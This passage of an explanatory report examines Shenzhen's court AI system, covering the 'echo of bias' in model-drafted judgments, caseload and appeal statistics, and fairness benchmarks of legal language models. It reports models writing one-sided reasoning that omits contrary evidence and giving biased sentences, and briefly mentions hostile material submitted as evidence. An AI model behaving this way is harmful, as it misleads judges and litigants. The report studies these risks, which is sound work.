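Liu and Li suggest that the model could remove this check. It receives the judge's decision and writes a well-organised argument for it, using the information that fits. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", Liu told HKU Bulletin in *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025). The judge reads the argument and feels surer, although it contains no new evidence. Liu calls this the "echo of bias". It differs from automation bias because the opinion was the judge's own to begin with.

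Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge's first view is wrong in 30 of 100 cases. If the judge writes the reasons and gets stuck in half of those 30, the judge gets 15 warnings that something is wrong. If a model writes the reasons instead, and can do so convincingly for nine out of ten wrong views, the judge gets only 3 warnings. The other 27 drafts read about as well as drafts for correct views.

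A convincing draft is evidence for the judge's view only if the model would have been less likely to write one if the view were wrong. This difference shrinks as models get better at arguing for any result, which is why Liu thinks more skilful models could make the problem worse. Better retrieval wouldn't solve it, since every article cited in a one-sided draft can be genuine.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Judges who write their own reasons can also talk themselves into a mistake, and many people become more attached to an opinion by defending it. The comparison should also be with how judges actually work. Zhang, Cao and Li (2024), in *A Qualitative Exploration of the Antecedents of Judges' Work Time Poverty*, found that judges with too little time speed up, work longer hours and concentrate on closing cases, which may harm the quality of their decisions. Such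 a judge may already adapt the reasons from an old judgment without much reflection, so using the model would reduce reflection less. If the model saves time, the judge could spend some of it reading the evidence. But time pressure can also weaken the third step, because careful revision takes time.

Liu and Li drew on research in the behavioural sciences to hypothesise that language models may reinforce judicial bias. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. HKU Bulletin overstated the evidence in 2025 when it reported that one line of Liu's work "has found" that models may do this. Liu said in June 2026 that there was not enough evidence to confirm the hypothesis and that it was more a worry he had as a researcher.

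### A delivery ten days late

A hypothetical contract dispute shows how an early mistake could go uncorrected through all three steps. A factory orders machine parts for 800,000 yuan, and the supplier promises to deliver them by 1 March or pay a penalty of 1% of the price per day of delay. The parts arrive on 11 March. The factory deducts 80,000 yuan, and the supplier sues for it. The file contains 140 pages of chat messages. In one of them, from February, the factory's manager wrote, "If it has to be the 15th, then the 15th." If that was an agreement to change the date, the parts came early and the factory owes the money.

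Before the hearing, the system describes the chats as messages urging delivery, which most of them are. It lists two disputed points, the length of the delay and the size of the penalty, and its suggested questions concern the same two. The supplier has no lawyer and spends most of the hearing explaining what went wrong at the port.

The judge looks through the chats and sees the manager's message, but she mistakes it for a complaint. She decides that the parts were ten days late and that the factory may keep the 80,000 yuan. She misread the message herself, although the summary had made her more likely to read it that way.

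The judge enters her decision, and the model writes the reasons. It cites article 577 of the Civil Code on liability for breach of contract and article 585 on agreed penalties. Both articles are real and relevant to a late delivery. The draft quotes three messages in which the manager complained about waiting. It leaves out the February message because the judge gave it no importance in her findings.

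The judge then opens both articles, corrects a date in the draft and cuts a repetitive paragraph. Her conclusion now looks stronger than when she first reached it, and every source she has checked is correct. If she had written the reasons herself, she might have reached the sentence "the parties did not change the delivery date" and wondered how she knew. Article 543 allows parties to change a contract by agreement, and looking it up might have led her to reread the message. She might also have written the sentence without questioning it.

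The error could still come to light if the supplier mentions the message in court or on appeal, or if the software flags it, as it flagged the loan agreements in Fu's case. A tired judge working without the software might also have missed the message. Whether the system makes such errors more or less common depends on how often its summaries catch something and how often its drafts conceal something. Liu and Li's interviews and one judge's success aren't enough to determine that.

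### Which judges found it useful

Liu recalls that many Shenzhen judges disliked the idea of using AI at first because learning a new way of working took effort. After trying the system, most changed their minds and began to use it often. One senior judge, who mainly handled complicated company cases, was impressed that the system retained details the judge could overlook even after writing down all the facts of a case.

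Judges who specialised in small loans remained uninterested. Their cases rarely need complicated reasoning, so a program that writes reasons saves them little work. Some judges found the system of limited use in extremely complex cases, and one thought it wasn't practical enough for cases that were too simple or too complex. Judges who had heard company cases for years disagreed, and were already using it to draft the reasoning in many complex cases.

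These judges may have meant different things by "complex". A company dispute can involve thousands of pages of contracts and payment records but a fairly ordinary legal question, and a model that indexes the documents is a great help. Another dispute may depend on a point of law that the statutes hardly address, and a model trained on earlier texts is less useful there. If this explanation is right, the length of a case file is a poor indicator of whether the software suits the case.

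This pattern would also make the echo of bias matter more. Judges who use the drafting function mainly where the reasoning takes effort are using it in the cases where writing the reasons themselves would be most likely to expose a mistake. Less would be lost if the model drafted the reasons in a routine loan claim, where writing them catches few mistakes anyway.

China Daily reported that Shenzhen courts had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. That is hard to reconcile with judges who saw little point in it, unless "used" includes automatic screening of new claims. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many judges chose to have the system draft their reasons.

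One court vice-president worried that the software would make strong judges stronger, because those who were good with AI would decide cases faster and the rest would fall behind. This seems to conflict with the court's hope that the software will help inexperienced judges, but both could happen if the inexperienced judges are also the ones who learn new software quickly.

Liu's best argument for an official system is that judges in China and elsewhere already use commercial chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT privately. These can invent law, and a judge who pastes in a case file may reveal private information. He would rather they used a model the court controls. The argument is convincing for courts whose judges would otherwise use commercial chatbots. It is less convincing for some courts in central and western China, which Liu notes have lighter caseloads and poorly digitised files.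 He leaves open whether the computing costs would be worthwhile there. Experts cited by Newsgd say Shenzhen's computers could handle about 700,000 cases a year but might struggle with the further training that different kinds of work require.

### The court's safeguards

The court has answers to many of these worries. Outside support for its safeguards varies from one to another, and even Liu, who provides some of it, works with the court.

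| Stated safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Support beyond the court's statements |
|---|---|---|
| No one-click conclusions; the judge settles the facts, the law and the result | A model deciding the case | Liu's interviewees described deciding before drafting |
| Legal sources that the judge can trace | Invented or misquoted law | Judges told Liu that invented articles were very rare |
| Logs of the system's analysis, the judge's decisions and other actions | Hidden misuse and unclear responsibility | None |
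| A justice-system network physically separate from the internet | Leaks and outside attacks | None |
| A full-time security officer who can review the system independently and veto its use | Unsafe software | None |
| Judges in development and testing | Software that doesn't fit judicial work | Liu reports that eleven judges worked on it full-time |

The ban on one-click conclusions prevents the most basic form of delegation, in which a judge lets the model decide the case. It would not have changed the contract dispute, because the judge supplied the conclusion herself. Traceable sources would have helped her if the draft had relied on a repealed article, but she checked the sources and they were correct.

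A system separated from the internet protects confidential files much better than a judge's private chatbot account does, but it can't keep out harmful material that a party submits as evidence. The court treats this risk as serious in its guidelines.

The value of the veto depends on what the security officer examines and whether he or she has ever used it. An expert on data leaks may certify a system as secure without noticing that its summaries tend to leave out one side's best evidence.

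Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, said that the system ensures "traceability and accountability throughout the process". The system's records are most useful to the court itself, which fits Lim and Akdemir's account of transparency in China. A supplier who lost 80,000 yuan would learn a lot from a log showing which messages the judge had opened, but the court hasn't announced any right to see it.

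As with deviation alerts, researchers could test part of Liu and Li's hypothesis by using the logs to count how often judges changed their first result. A low count could mean that the first decisions were right or that the judges revised carelessly. The count would be more informative if researchers could compare it with the count from otherwise similar cases in which judges wrote the reasons themselves.

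The court's claim that judges helped build the system is among its better supported ones. According to the white paper, 40 judges helped to develop it, more than 300 tested it, and over 3,000 judges and assistants used it and gave feedback. Liu thinks this matters because different kinds of cases cause different difficulties, and the judges who hear them know best where they need help. Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, shares Ji's concern that technology firms in such projects in effect take part in judging. The judges' involvement partly answers this concern, because eleven judges working full-time on a product can catch many of a company's misunderstandings of the law, although they may not be able to tell how a change to the underlying model will affect its summaries. The figures on development and testing don't include litigants or their lawyers, who might have asked for different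 things.

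## What court statistics show about speed and quality

The Shenzhen court's statistics cover every case in the city, which interviews with about twenty people can't do. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's summary of the September 2026 white paper, the city's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025. That was 744 per judge, 249 more than in 2024. *深圳市の裁判官、1人当たりの事件数744件*, a Japanese-language news report by イ, puts the 2025 average for Guangdong province at 483 per judge. AsiaNews gives a national average of 354 for 2024.

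The white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts reversed rulings or sent them back for retrial fell by 65%. It is hard to tell how much of these declines the software caused, partly because the figures use different comparison periods.

| Figure for 2025 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed per judge | +249, or about 50% | 2024, when the main system ran for half the year |
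| Cases closed per judge per month | +60% | The time before the launch in June 2024, with no months named |
| Appeal rate | −48% | Not stated |
| Reversal and remand rate | −65% | Not stated |

### Who counts as a judge, and what counts as a case

A total of 744 cases a year is 62 a month, so a rise of 60% implies about 39 a month before the launch. If judges kept that pace in the first half of 2024, they must have closed about 44 a month in the second half to reach the year's average of 495. On these figures, most of the increase came in 2025, at least six months after the launch. This could be because judges took time to learn the software, or because a management reform began in 2025.

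China Daily reported much faster progress. Between July and September 2024, judges in civil and commercial cases closed 49 cases a month each, up from 33 a year earlier, a rise of 48.5%. The courts closed 87,000 such cases in those three months. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that this total was 31% higher than a year before. Output per judge can grow faster than total output only if the number of judges falls, and these figures imply a drop of about 12%, from roughly 670 judges to 590. The remaining judges may well have worked faster, but a court can also raise its average by no longer counting people who handle few cases.

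The annual figures raise the same doubt. A total of 773,828 cases at 744 per judge implies about 1,040 judges, but China Daily counted 1,173 and said that each handled nearly 600 cases a year. With 1,173 judges, the average for 2025 would be about 660, only a tenth more than "nearly 600". The newspaper's figure may refer to an earlier year or include cases that were still open, so 660 isn't a better estimate than the court's 744. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the 50% rise without knowing how the court counted.

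National totals are also hard to compare. Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025) reports that courts received over 46 million cases in 2024. Zhang Jun's March 2026 work report gives 37.486 million for 2025, up 10.8%, which implies about 33.8 million for 2024. The SPC evidently changed what it counts, which removed some 12 million cases from the 2024 total. It is unclear which count the national average of 354 is based on.

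### Other reasons for a faster court

A before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made in the same period. The white paper explains the results more carefully than some of the press coverage, attributing them jointly to AI, better trial management, more specialised handling of cases and measures to motivate staff. If a court gives all its small-loan disputes to one team, for example, that team will probably work faster even without a language model. The reforms may also strengthen each other, in which case statisticians could not assign AI a fixed share of the result.

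Shenzhen's 2024 average of 495 was already 40% above the national average of 354, so comparing the city's 744 with the national figure overstates the software's effect.

A court can also close more cases because people bring more of them. Li (2025), in *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation*, studied the opening of China's three internet courts at different dates and found that litigation rose substantially in the cities that got one. Li attributes the increase to the lower cost of suing, which leads some people to go to court who would otherwise have settled or done nothing. Many of them may have had good claims, so the increase can be a benefit, but it makes a rise in closed cases weak evidence of how quickly the court handles each one.

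Some departments can also fare worse than an average suggests. In fieldwork at a county court, Zhang Qichen (2025, *红利差异与组织失序*) found that the enforcement department, which makes debtors pay, got less help from technology than the other departments. Its staff shortage worsened, and it sacrificed quality for speed to meet its targets.

### How much judges used the system

The white paper's use counts run to 31 August 2026. Besides the 609,000 case files, 269,000 hearings and 678,000 documents, it reports that models and agents completed 35.451 million tasks. The system also supplied 22.746 million answers or other items of legal information, "deeply" assisted more than 700,000 cases, and screened more than 1.3 million applications to file a case. If the 35 million tasks include the items of legal information, those items make up nearly two-thirds of the total, and judges have used the system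 mainly to look things up.

Many cases do not receive "deep" assistance. Shenzhen closed more cases in 2025 alone than the system deeply assisted in its first 26 months. Some of the difference is probably enforcement work, where a tool that drafts legal reasoning is of little use. The totals don't show how often judges accepted, rewrote or discarded a draft, which would be better evidence of who decides.

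### Fewer appeals and reversals

A losing party may decide not to appeal because it finds the judgment convincing. The court would presumably prefer this explanation, and it may be right in many cases. The fall in appeals is also evidence against the simplest fear about the software, that faster judges would issue many bad rulings for parties to contest.

But appeals can fall for other reasons. If more parties settle, there are fewer judgments to appeal. If more disputes go through the small-claims procedure, where the first judgment is final, fewer can be appealed. Well-written reasoning can also discourage a party who ought to appeal, like the supplier in the contract dispute whose best evidence the draft left out. Courts also have an incentive to keep the rate low, since appeal and reversal rates are among the official measures of their performance.

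Appeal rates also respond to reforms unrelated to AI. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, examined a reform that moved control of local courts' money and personnel from local to provincial governments. Courts adopted it at different times, so those with the reform could be compared with those still without it. Under the reform, local defendants won 7.3% less often against plaintiffs from elsewhere, and parties appealed less.

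The national appeal rate for one group of civil and commercial cases fell 19.5% in a year, to 2.88% in 2025, according to the Xinhua report *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (冯, 2026). Requests for a retrial fell by 37%. If Shenzhen's 48% fall is also a one-year change in similar cases, and the city would otherwise have followed the national trend, a fall of about 35% remains unexplained (0.52 / 0.805 ≈ 0.65), which is still large. If the court was comparing 2025 with 2023, however, the national trend could explain more of the fall.

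The meaning of the 65% fall in the reversal rate depends on whether the court calculates it as a share of all judgments or of appeals. If 1,000 judgments originally led to 100 appeals and 10 reversals, a 48% fall in the appeal rate would leave 52 appeals. If the reversal rate is a share of all judgments, there would be 3.5 reversals, and an appeal's chance of success would fall by only a third, from 10% to 6.7%. Much of the improvement would then come from fewer people appealing. If the rate is a share of appeals, the chance of success would fall from 10% to 3.5%, which is much more remarkable. Either result could mean that lower courts made fewer mistakes or that higher courts were less willing to correct them.

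Appeals from Shenzhen's district courts go to the city's intermediate court, which built the system, so the court that checks these rulings isn't independent of the project either. 第一财经 reports that judges at both levels use the system. If both rely on the same incomplete summary, the appeal may fail and the error will lower the reversal rate.

### How much time a judge has per case

Someone has to check what the software produces, so it matters how long judges have for each case. Assume a judge works 2,000 hours a year:

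2,000 / 495 ≈ 4.0 hours per case in 2024

2,000 / 744 ≈ 2.7 hours per case in 2025

A judge with 744 cases has about 81 minutes less for each than before. The software has to save more than that on an average case to give the judge more time for the rest of the work than before, and if it saves less, the judge has to hurry. China Daily reports that drafting a document used to take an hour and now takes under five minutes. That would save about 55 minutes per case, if the hour was the judge's own and the case needs only one such document. The other 26 minutes or so would have to come from reading files and preparing hearings. The white paper's example of a file that once took a whole day to sort can't be typical, because judges had only about four hours for the average case.

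The calculation leaves out the judges' assistants and clerks, who do much of the preparation. It also excludes overtime, which would add hours, and meetings, training and administration, which would reduce them. In a case before a panel, several judges may need to read the same file.

Most importantly, 2.7 hours is an average, and judges spend more time on some cases than on others. If 600 of the 744 cases are simple and take an hour and a half each, the judge has about 1,100 hours left for the other 144, or more than seven and a half hours each. That may be enough for careful work, as long as the software hasn't marked any difficult cases as simple.

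In 2022, Xu Jianfeng, who directed the SPC's information centre, and his colleagues published an article on the smart-court system in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to Chen, they claimed that AI had cut judges' average workload by over a third, and that the system had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours and society more than 300 billion yuan from 2019 to 2021. These are estimates by people responsible for the technology, and they concern tools that predate language models. They are also hard to reconcile with judges' later caseloads. According to the SPC's work report of March 2024, courts closed 45.268 million cases in 2023, 13.4% more than the year before. Shenzhen began building a new system that year because its judges had too many cases. The tools may have saved time that judges then spent on new cases, but the judges were still overloaded.

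### A better comparison

The 23 courts in 11 provinces that are trying out Shenzhen's functions could provide better evidence, especially if they start at different times. Researchers could then compare changes in courts that have the software with changes in courts that don't have it yet, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, one court starts using the software in January, and its output rises from 300 to 360 cases per judge over the year. A similar court doesn't start until a year later, and its output rises from 320 to 350 over the same period. The estimated effect is the first court's gain of 60 minus the second's gain of 30, or 30 cases per judge.

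Subtracting the second court's gain removes the effect of anything that influenced both courts equally, such as a national increase in lawsuits or a new SPC target. The method works only if the two courts would have changed by the same amount without the pilot. That is doubtful if the SPC picked well-equipped courts with ambitious presidents, who may be introducing other reforms at the same time. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether the courts were already diverging before the pilot. Drawing lots to decide which courts start first would be safer, and easy for the SPC to do.

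The courts in the trial would need to count judges and cases in the same way throughout. Because appeal rates are an ambiguous measure of quality, it would also help if experienced judges from other provinces graded a sample of judgments without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. This is somewhat urgent because 第一财经 reports that all courts will get the functions after the trial, which would leave no courts without them for comparison.

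A court could switch the drafting function on or off at random for each case. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that most studies outside the laboratory compare outcomes before and after a court introduces a tool, some with more careful statistical designs. It describes only one field experiment that randomised access to a tool, which was software that assesses defendants' risk.

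### Existing studies of smart courts

The closest thing to such a study in China is *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo 2025), which uses 66 million court documents to track the switch from court staff to software in assigning cases to judges. Eight provinces adopted random assignment and 18 adopted machine learning, in which a program learns from earlier cases which judge to choose. They switched at different times between 2014 and 2020, so Zuo could compare provinces that had installed a system with those that had chosen the same type but not yet installed it.

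Random assignment lowered an index of court performance by 0.054, roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation, mainly because parties appealed more often. An index of judges' effort fell by 0.114, as judgments became shorter and cited fewer legal provisions. Assignment by machine learning did not significantly change either index. Zuo's explanation is that experienced judges used to get somewhat harder cases, a pattern that random assignment ended and machine learning partly preserved by imitating past choices. This is a modest achievement for the software, though the software may have made favouritism in assigning cases harder, which was one purpose of the reform.

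Zuo's paper is a preliminary draft marked as not for citation, so the estimates may change. They also depend on the assumption that provinces didn't adopt the software in response to their courts' performance, and Zuo was still testing that assumption. The effort index would be useless for Shenzhen's system. A language model can lengthen a judgment and add citations in seconds, so longer judgments would no longer indicate more effort.

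Other studies look at businesses. Miao, Li and He (2025), in *数字司法改革与企业投资*, compared places that joined a "mobile micro-court" pilot at different times and found that companies invested significantly more after the pilot reached them. The effect was larger for non-state firms and in places with weaker financial markets. Miao, Li and He think the increase came from better access to courts, more openness and better judicial quality. The result is encouraging for the wider digital programme, but investment is only an indirect measure of whether judges decide well. Wanyi Chen (2026), in *Smart Courts and Corporate Innovation in China*, describes data for a similar study, with 12,121 yearly observations of companies and the SPC's own ratings of how "smart" each court is. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether innovation is linked to the qualities the SPC rewards, which may not be the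 ones that help litigants.

Castelliano, Grajzl and Watanabe (2023) studied courts more directly, using monthly data from Brazilian labour courts and methods meant to allow for the possibility that better courts went digital first. They found that electronic case files raised judges' productivity and shortened cases. Some of the gains that Chinese courts attribute to AI may therefore come from digitisation alone.

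### Judgments that outsiders can't read

Outside researchers could check many of the Shenzhen court's claims themselves if they had all the judgments. They could match each first-instance ruling with its appeal, count the reversals and see which kinds of cases had changed. 第一财经 gives the number of judgments that courts put on the public website each year:

| Year | Judgments published (millions) |
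|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

In 2023, courts published about one judgment for every nine cases they closed. Some documents are missing for legitimate reasons, since many cases end without a judgment and the law keeps some judgments private. For 2025, the ratio is closer to one in three, but part of that increase comes from the SPC's smaller count of cases.

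Courts may not have chosen at random which judgments to publish, so even a sample of 11 million could mislead. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases in each of two years, and a higher court reverses 100 of them each year. In the first year the court publishes every ruling, and a researcher finds a reversal rate of 10%. In the second year it publishes 480 of the rulings that stood and only 20 of those that were reversed. The researcher now finds a rate of 4%, although the actual rate is still 10%.

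Researchers can limit the problem. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in language models that uses Chinese judgments, repeats its analysis without cases filed before 2014, when new rules first required courts to publish most rulings. Zuo repeats the analysis without the courts that disclosed least. Neither method helps much with Shenzhen, whose main system went into use in June 2024. National publication nearly doubled that year, so the judgments available from before and after the launch may differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

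Judges and other court staff have had a fuller collection of judgments since January 2024, when the SPC opened a database on the courts' internal network. The SPC could use it to test the claims about appeals and reversals, but nobody outside the courts could repeat the test.

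## Tests of legal models and of people using them

Researchers can test a language model without a court's permission by giving it old Chinese cases and comparing its answers with the courts' decisions, or by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the answer changes. These tests measure how well the model performs alone. Researchers have run far fewer experiments with people to find out how well judges decide with a model's help.

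### One kidnapping, three courts

The most extensive fairness test on Chinese cases is *LLMs on Trial*, which varies 65 facts, while earlier benchmarks varied at most nine. The researchers took 1,100 criminal judgments annotated by legal experts and told each model to act as a judge and give the charge, the verdict, the type of punishment and its length in months. They then changed only one fact in the text and asked again.

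In the sample prompt, a defendant kidnapped someone and attacked them with a knife. Versions of such a case name a primary, intermediate or high court as the one hearing it. The crime is the same in each version, so the sentence should be too. But GLM-4, a Chinese model, gave prison sentences that were on average about 5% longer when the text named an intermediate court, and 7% longer when it named a high court, than when it named a primary court.

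Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so a model trained on real judgments can learn to associate those courts with long sentences. In the kidnapping case, the model's input already described what the kidnapper did, so the name of the court added nothing about how serious the crime was, even if a court's level is arguably a legitimate clue to that.

### Facts that should not matter

Of the 65 facts, 25 concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity, wealth and household registration. The other 40 concern procedure, from the judge's age to whether the court broadcast the trial. Together they have 161 possible values, which gives 177,100 versions of the 1,100 cases. The researchers left out cases where a fact matters legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery trial.

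They tested 16 models, six of them Chinese, all released between January 2024 and January 2025. The table shows the results for the 15 they ran at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | How often the answer changed when one fact changed | 7.5% to 58.8% of cases, depending on the model |
| Bias | Whether a fact made sentences systematically longer or shorter | More biased values than chance would produce in 14 of 15 models |
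| Unequal error | Whether a model missed the real sentence by more for some groups than for others | Significant in 14 of 15 models |

The median model changed its answer in about 17% of cases. Some of these changes are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, inconsistency rose to between 28% and 84%. Isolating the effect of the altered fact would require subtracting the rate at which answers change when the text stays the same.

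The measure of bias is less affected by noise. The researchers ran a regression on the logarithm of the sentence, comparing each case only with altered versions of itself. They tested 96 values this way, each against a reference value such as "male" or "primary court". At a significance threshold of 10%, about ten values would look biased by chance. The models had between 12 and 39 such values. The comparisons reuse the same judgments, so they aren't fully independent and the exact probabilities are doubtful, but this could hardly explain a count as high as 39.

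According to *LLMs on Trial*, the models' biases tend to mirror those that earlier research found in real courts, such as leniency towards women, but the results varied by model. GLM-4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's, while GLM-4 Flash gave them sentences about 6% longer. GLM-4 Flash was also about 9% more lenient to ethnic minority defendants than to Han Chinese ones, while GLM-4 was slightly harsher to them. A court therefore can't infer one model's bias from another's, even if the same company made both, as with these two. Shenzhen's developers have updated their system more than 500 times, so they would have to repeat such a test regularly.

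Unequal error is different from bias. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for men and women alike. A model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women is biased, but it misses by 50 months for both. If it predicts 160 and 200, it misses by 10 months for men and 50 for women, so its error is also unequal. In this test, every version of a case has the same real sentence and most predictions were too harsh, so a fact that lengthened the predicted sentence usually increased the error too. This helps explain why the researchers found that the two measures rise together.

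On average, the models' predictions missed the real sentence by 65 months, or 219% of its length. A prediction can't fall short by more than 100%, so an average that high must come mostly from predictions that were far too long. The more accurate models also showed more bias. The researchers suggest that models that learn the patterns in real judgments also learn the prejudices in them. The link may also arise partly because random answers make bias harder to detect, so a model that looks fair on this measure may only be erratic.

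Larger and newer models were no fairer, but the models tested were released within only about a year of each other, and most were small or medium-sized and lacked the step-by-step reasoning that has since become common. Their scores are therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The method is less outdated, and a court could apply it to any system it uses.

No judge read the altered files, so the test can't show whether judges would have done better. *Man and machine* lists studies that found anchoring, hindsight bias and bias against outsiders in human judges, and extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned asylum cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, researchers gave two fictional cases of rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, though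 consistent sentences can still be unfair. The researchers also measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which assumes that the judges' mistakes cancel out.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. They found that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. That tendency would be of doubtful value in China, where most earlier judgments don't bind later courts.

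### What Faxin learned, and which answers count as right

None of these studies tested a model built by a Chinese court. The SPC's own model, the Faxin language model, has no public test score. In *AI for China's Courts*, Sprick (2026) describes the model's training but finds it unclear how the SPC tested it.

The training data came from four collections: the public judgments website, with almost 160 million decisions; the newer database of selected cases; Faxin's library of laws, cases and academic writing; and the internal question-and-answer service for court staff. A division of the People's Court Press manages the project. A Tsinghua University laboratory and ModelBest, a company that grew out of the university, developed the model. According to Sprick, it is based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. *LLMs on Trial* tested two Qwen models and found 25 biased values in one and 30 in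 the other, but Faxin's further training may have removed some of these biases or added others.

Faxin also has to meet political requirements. Its marketing promises a "correct political orientation" and "value alignment", and the SPC's 2022 Opinions require judicial AI to follow the Socialist Core Values, an official list of national, social and personal virtues. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI lists violations of these values as a safety risk, along with discrimination by sex, religion, age or health. Developers therefore have an official reason to test for discrimination, as *LLMs on Trial* does, as well as for political conformity.

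Sprick uses a question from LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal models, to show how an answer key can mix law and politics. The question, taken from the state judicial examination, is which of four phrases does not belong to the "socialist rule of law". The correct answer is "openness and fairness". The other three phrases are "ruling the country based on laws", "law enforcement for the people" and "serving the bigger picture".

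The question is less cynical than it looks in translation, because it mainly tests whether a candidate remembers the exact wording of an official formula. One of the formula's five elements is "fairness and justice" (公平正义), which the wrong phrase closely resembles. But the formula does make "serving the bigger picture", or supporting the aims of the Party and the state, part of the rule of law. In a dispute over a demolished house, the statute might favour the owner while those aims favour the city's new railway. A model that can choose the right phrase in the examination may still be no help to a judge who has to decide which of the two prevails.

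Sprick reports that models predicted prison sentences remarkably well on LawBench, which is hard to reconcile with the average error of more than five years in *LLMs on Trial*. The two tests used different cases and scoring, and a model's rating can depend heavily on such choices. On LawBench, performance dropped sharply when models had to cite or apply the relevant articles of law.

### Drafting reasons and rulings

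Newer models still have that weakness. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the opening, background and findings of fact from 3,462 Chinese judgments issued between 2019 and 2024, and had each model write the court's reasoning and ruling. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and two built for law.

The statute score, called F1, compares the articles in the draft with those in the real judgment. Suppose the court cited five articles and the model cites four, of which three match. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of citations on both sides:

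2 × 3 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67

For money, the score is 1 minus the difference between the two amounts as a fraction of the larger, so a fine of 9,000 yuan instead of 12,000 scores 0.75. The table gives the best score among the nine models.

| Task | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the same articles as the court | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Identifying the disputed points | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
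| Covering the court's reasons | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Fines or payments | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The models named the criminal charge almost perfectly, with a best score of 0.98. Their overall scores were lower in civil cases, which make up most of a Chinese court's work, and lowest in administrative cases, where a citizen sues the state. Legal training didn't guarantee an advantage. LegalOne, a small legal model, matched much larger general models on criminal cases but fell behind them on administrative ones.

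These results complicate Liu's view that finding the right article is a fairly easy task for a program.

The statute scores probably make the models look worse than they are. The prompt gave them worked examples but no legal database to search, whereas Shenzhen's system retrieves the law before drafting. The Civil Code also replaced several older statutes in January 2021, midway through the period the judgments come from. A model that cited the Code in a 2019 case would lose points even if the rule had not changed.

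In other ways, the test makes the models look better than they are. They received findings of fact that a judge had already written, often with the result in mind, so the judge had done much of the hardest work. Their answers are also graded against the real judgment, so if the judge overlooked the message that changed a delivery date, a model that repeats the mistake gets full marks. Hu and colleagues could not rule out that some models had been trained on the judgments. They warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is ready for use.

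### People who decide with a model's help

Liu and Li's experiment with judges on the echo of bias is the closest Chinese evidence on people using legal models. The result was mixed, and their abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it supports neither a confident warning about bias nor an assurance that judges are immune to it.

A stronger test of accuracy from the United States is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studied debt cases in Los Angeles where the court ruled for the creditor, usually because the debtor had never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 of these cases and found that the court should have rejected 4% outright and reduced the amount in another 10%.

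The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends an answer and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a controlled experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. For the average requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many pages, with up to 62% fewer errors. They also changed the defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex, and the assistant's own accuracy hardly changed. The models in *LLMs on Trial* did much worse, perhaps because checking whether a document contains a date leaves less room for prejudice than choosing a prison term.

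The participants were students who had more time than court staff do, and their questions mostly had definite answers. The experiment therefore supports tools like the evidence checks in Shanghai's 206 System more than it supports tools that draft legal reasoning. A student who doubts the assistant can usually resolve the doubt by reading the highlighted page, but a judge who doubts a paragraph of legal argument has to think it through again.

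An experiment in Pakistan did involve sitting judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received the AI assistant JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved 6.3% more, and appeals fell slightly.

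That is far below the 50% rise in cases per judge that Shenzhen reported, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because only some of the judges in a Pakistani district had the tool. Random assignment makes the smaller figure much easier to believe. Training increased judges' use of the assistant about fourfold. Trained judges asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are hard to spot, and more often had it improve or summarise a text. The main outcomes were output, appeals and writing quality, none of which measured how often judges noticed that JudgeGPT was wrong.

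### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and litigants also bring AI errors into court. The Beijing court that Lim and Akdemir cite caught the fake cases submitted to it, but that doesn't show how often courts miss them, because the ones they miss go unreported.

There are many opportunities for such mistakes. Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025) reports that 93% of lawyers and trainees use AI, though much of that use is summarising files and drafting emails, memos and contracts.

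A judge can look up a suspicious case number in the courts' internal database, but the opposing lawyer has only the public website, which leaves out most decisions. If the lawyer can't find a case there, it may be invented or just unpublished. So most of the checking is left to the judge, who has the least time for it.

### A better model can leave more errors

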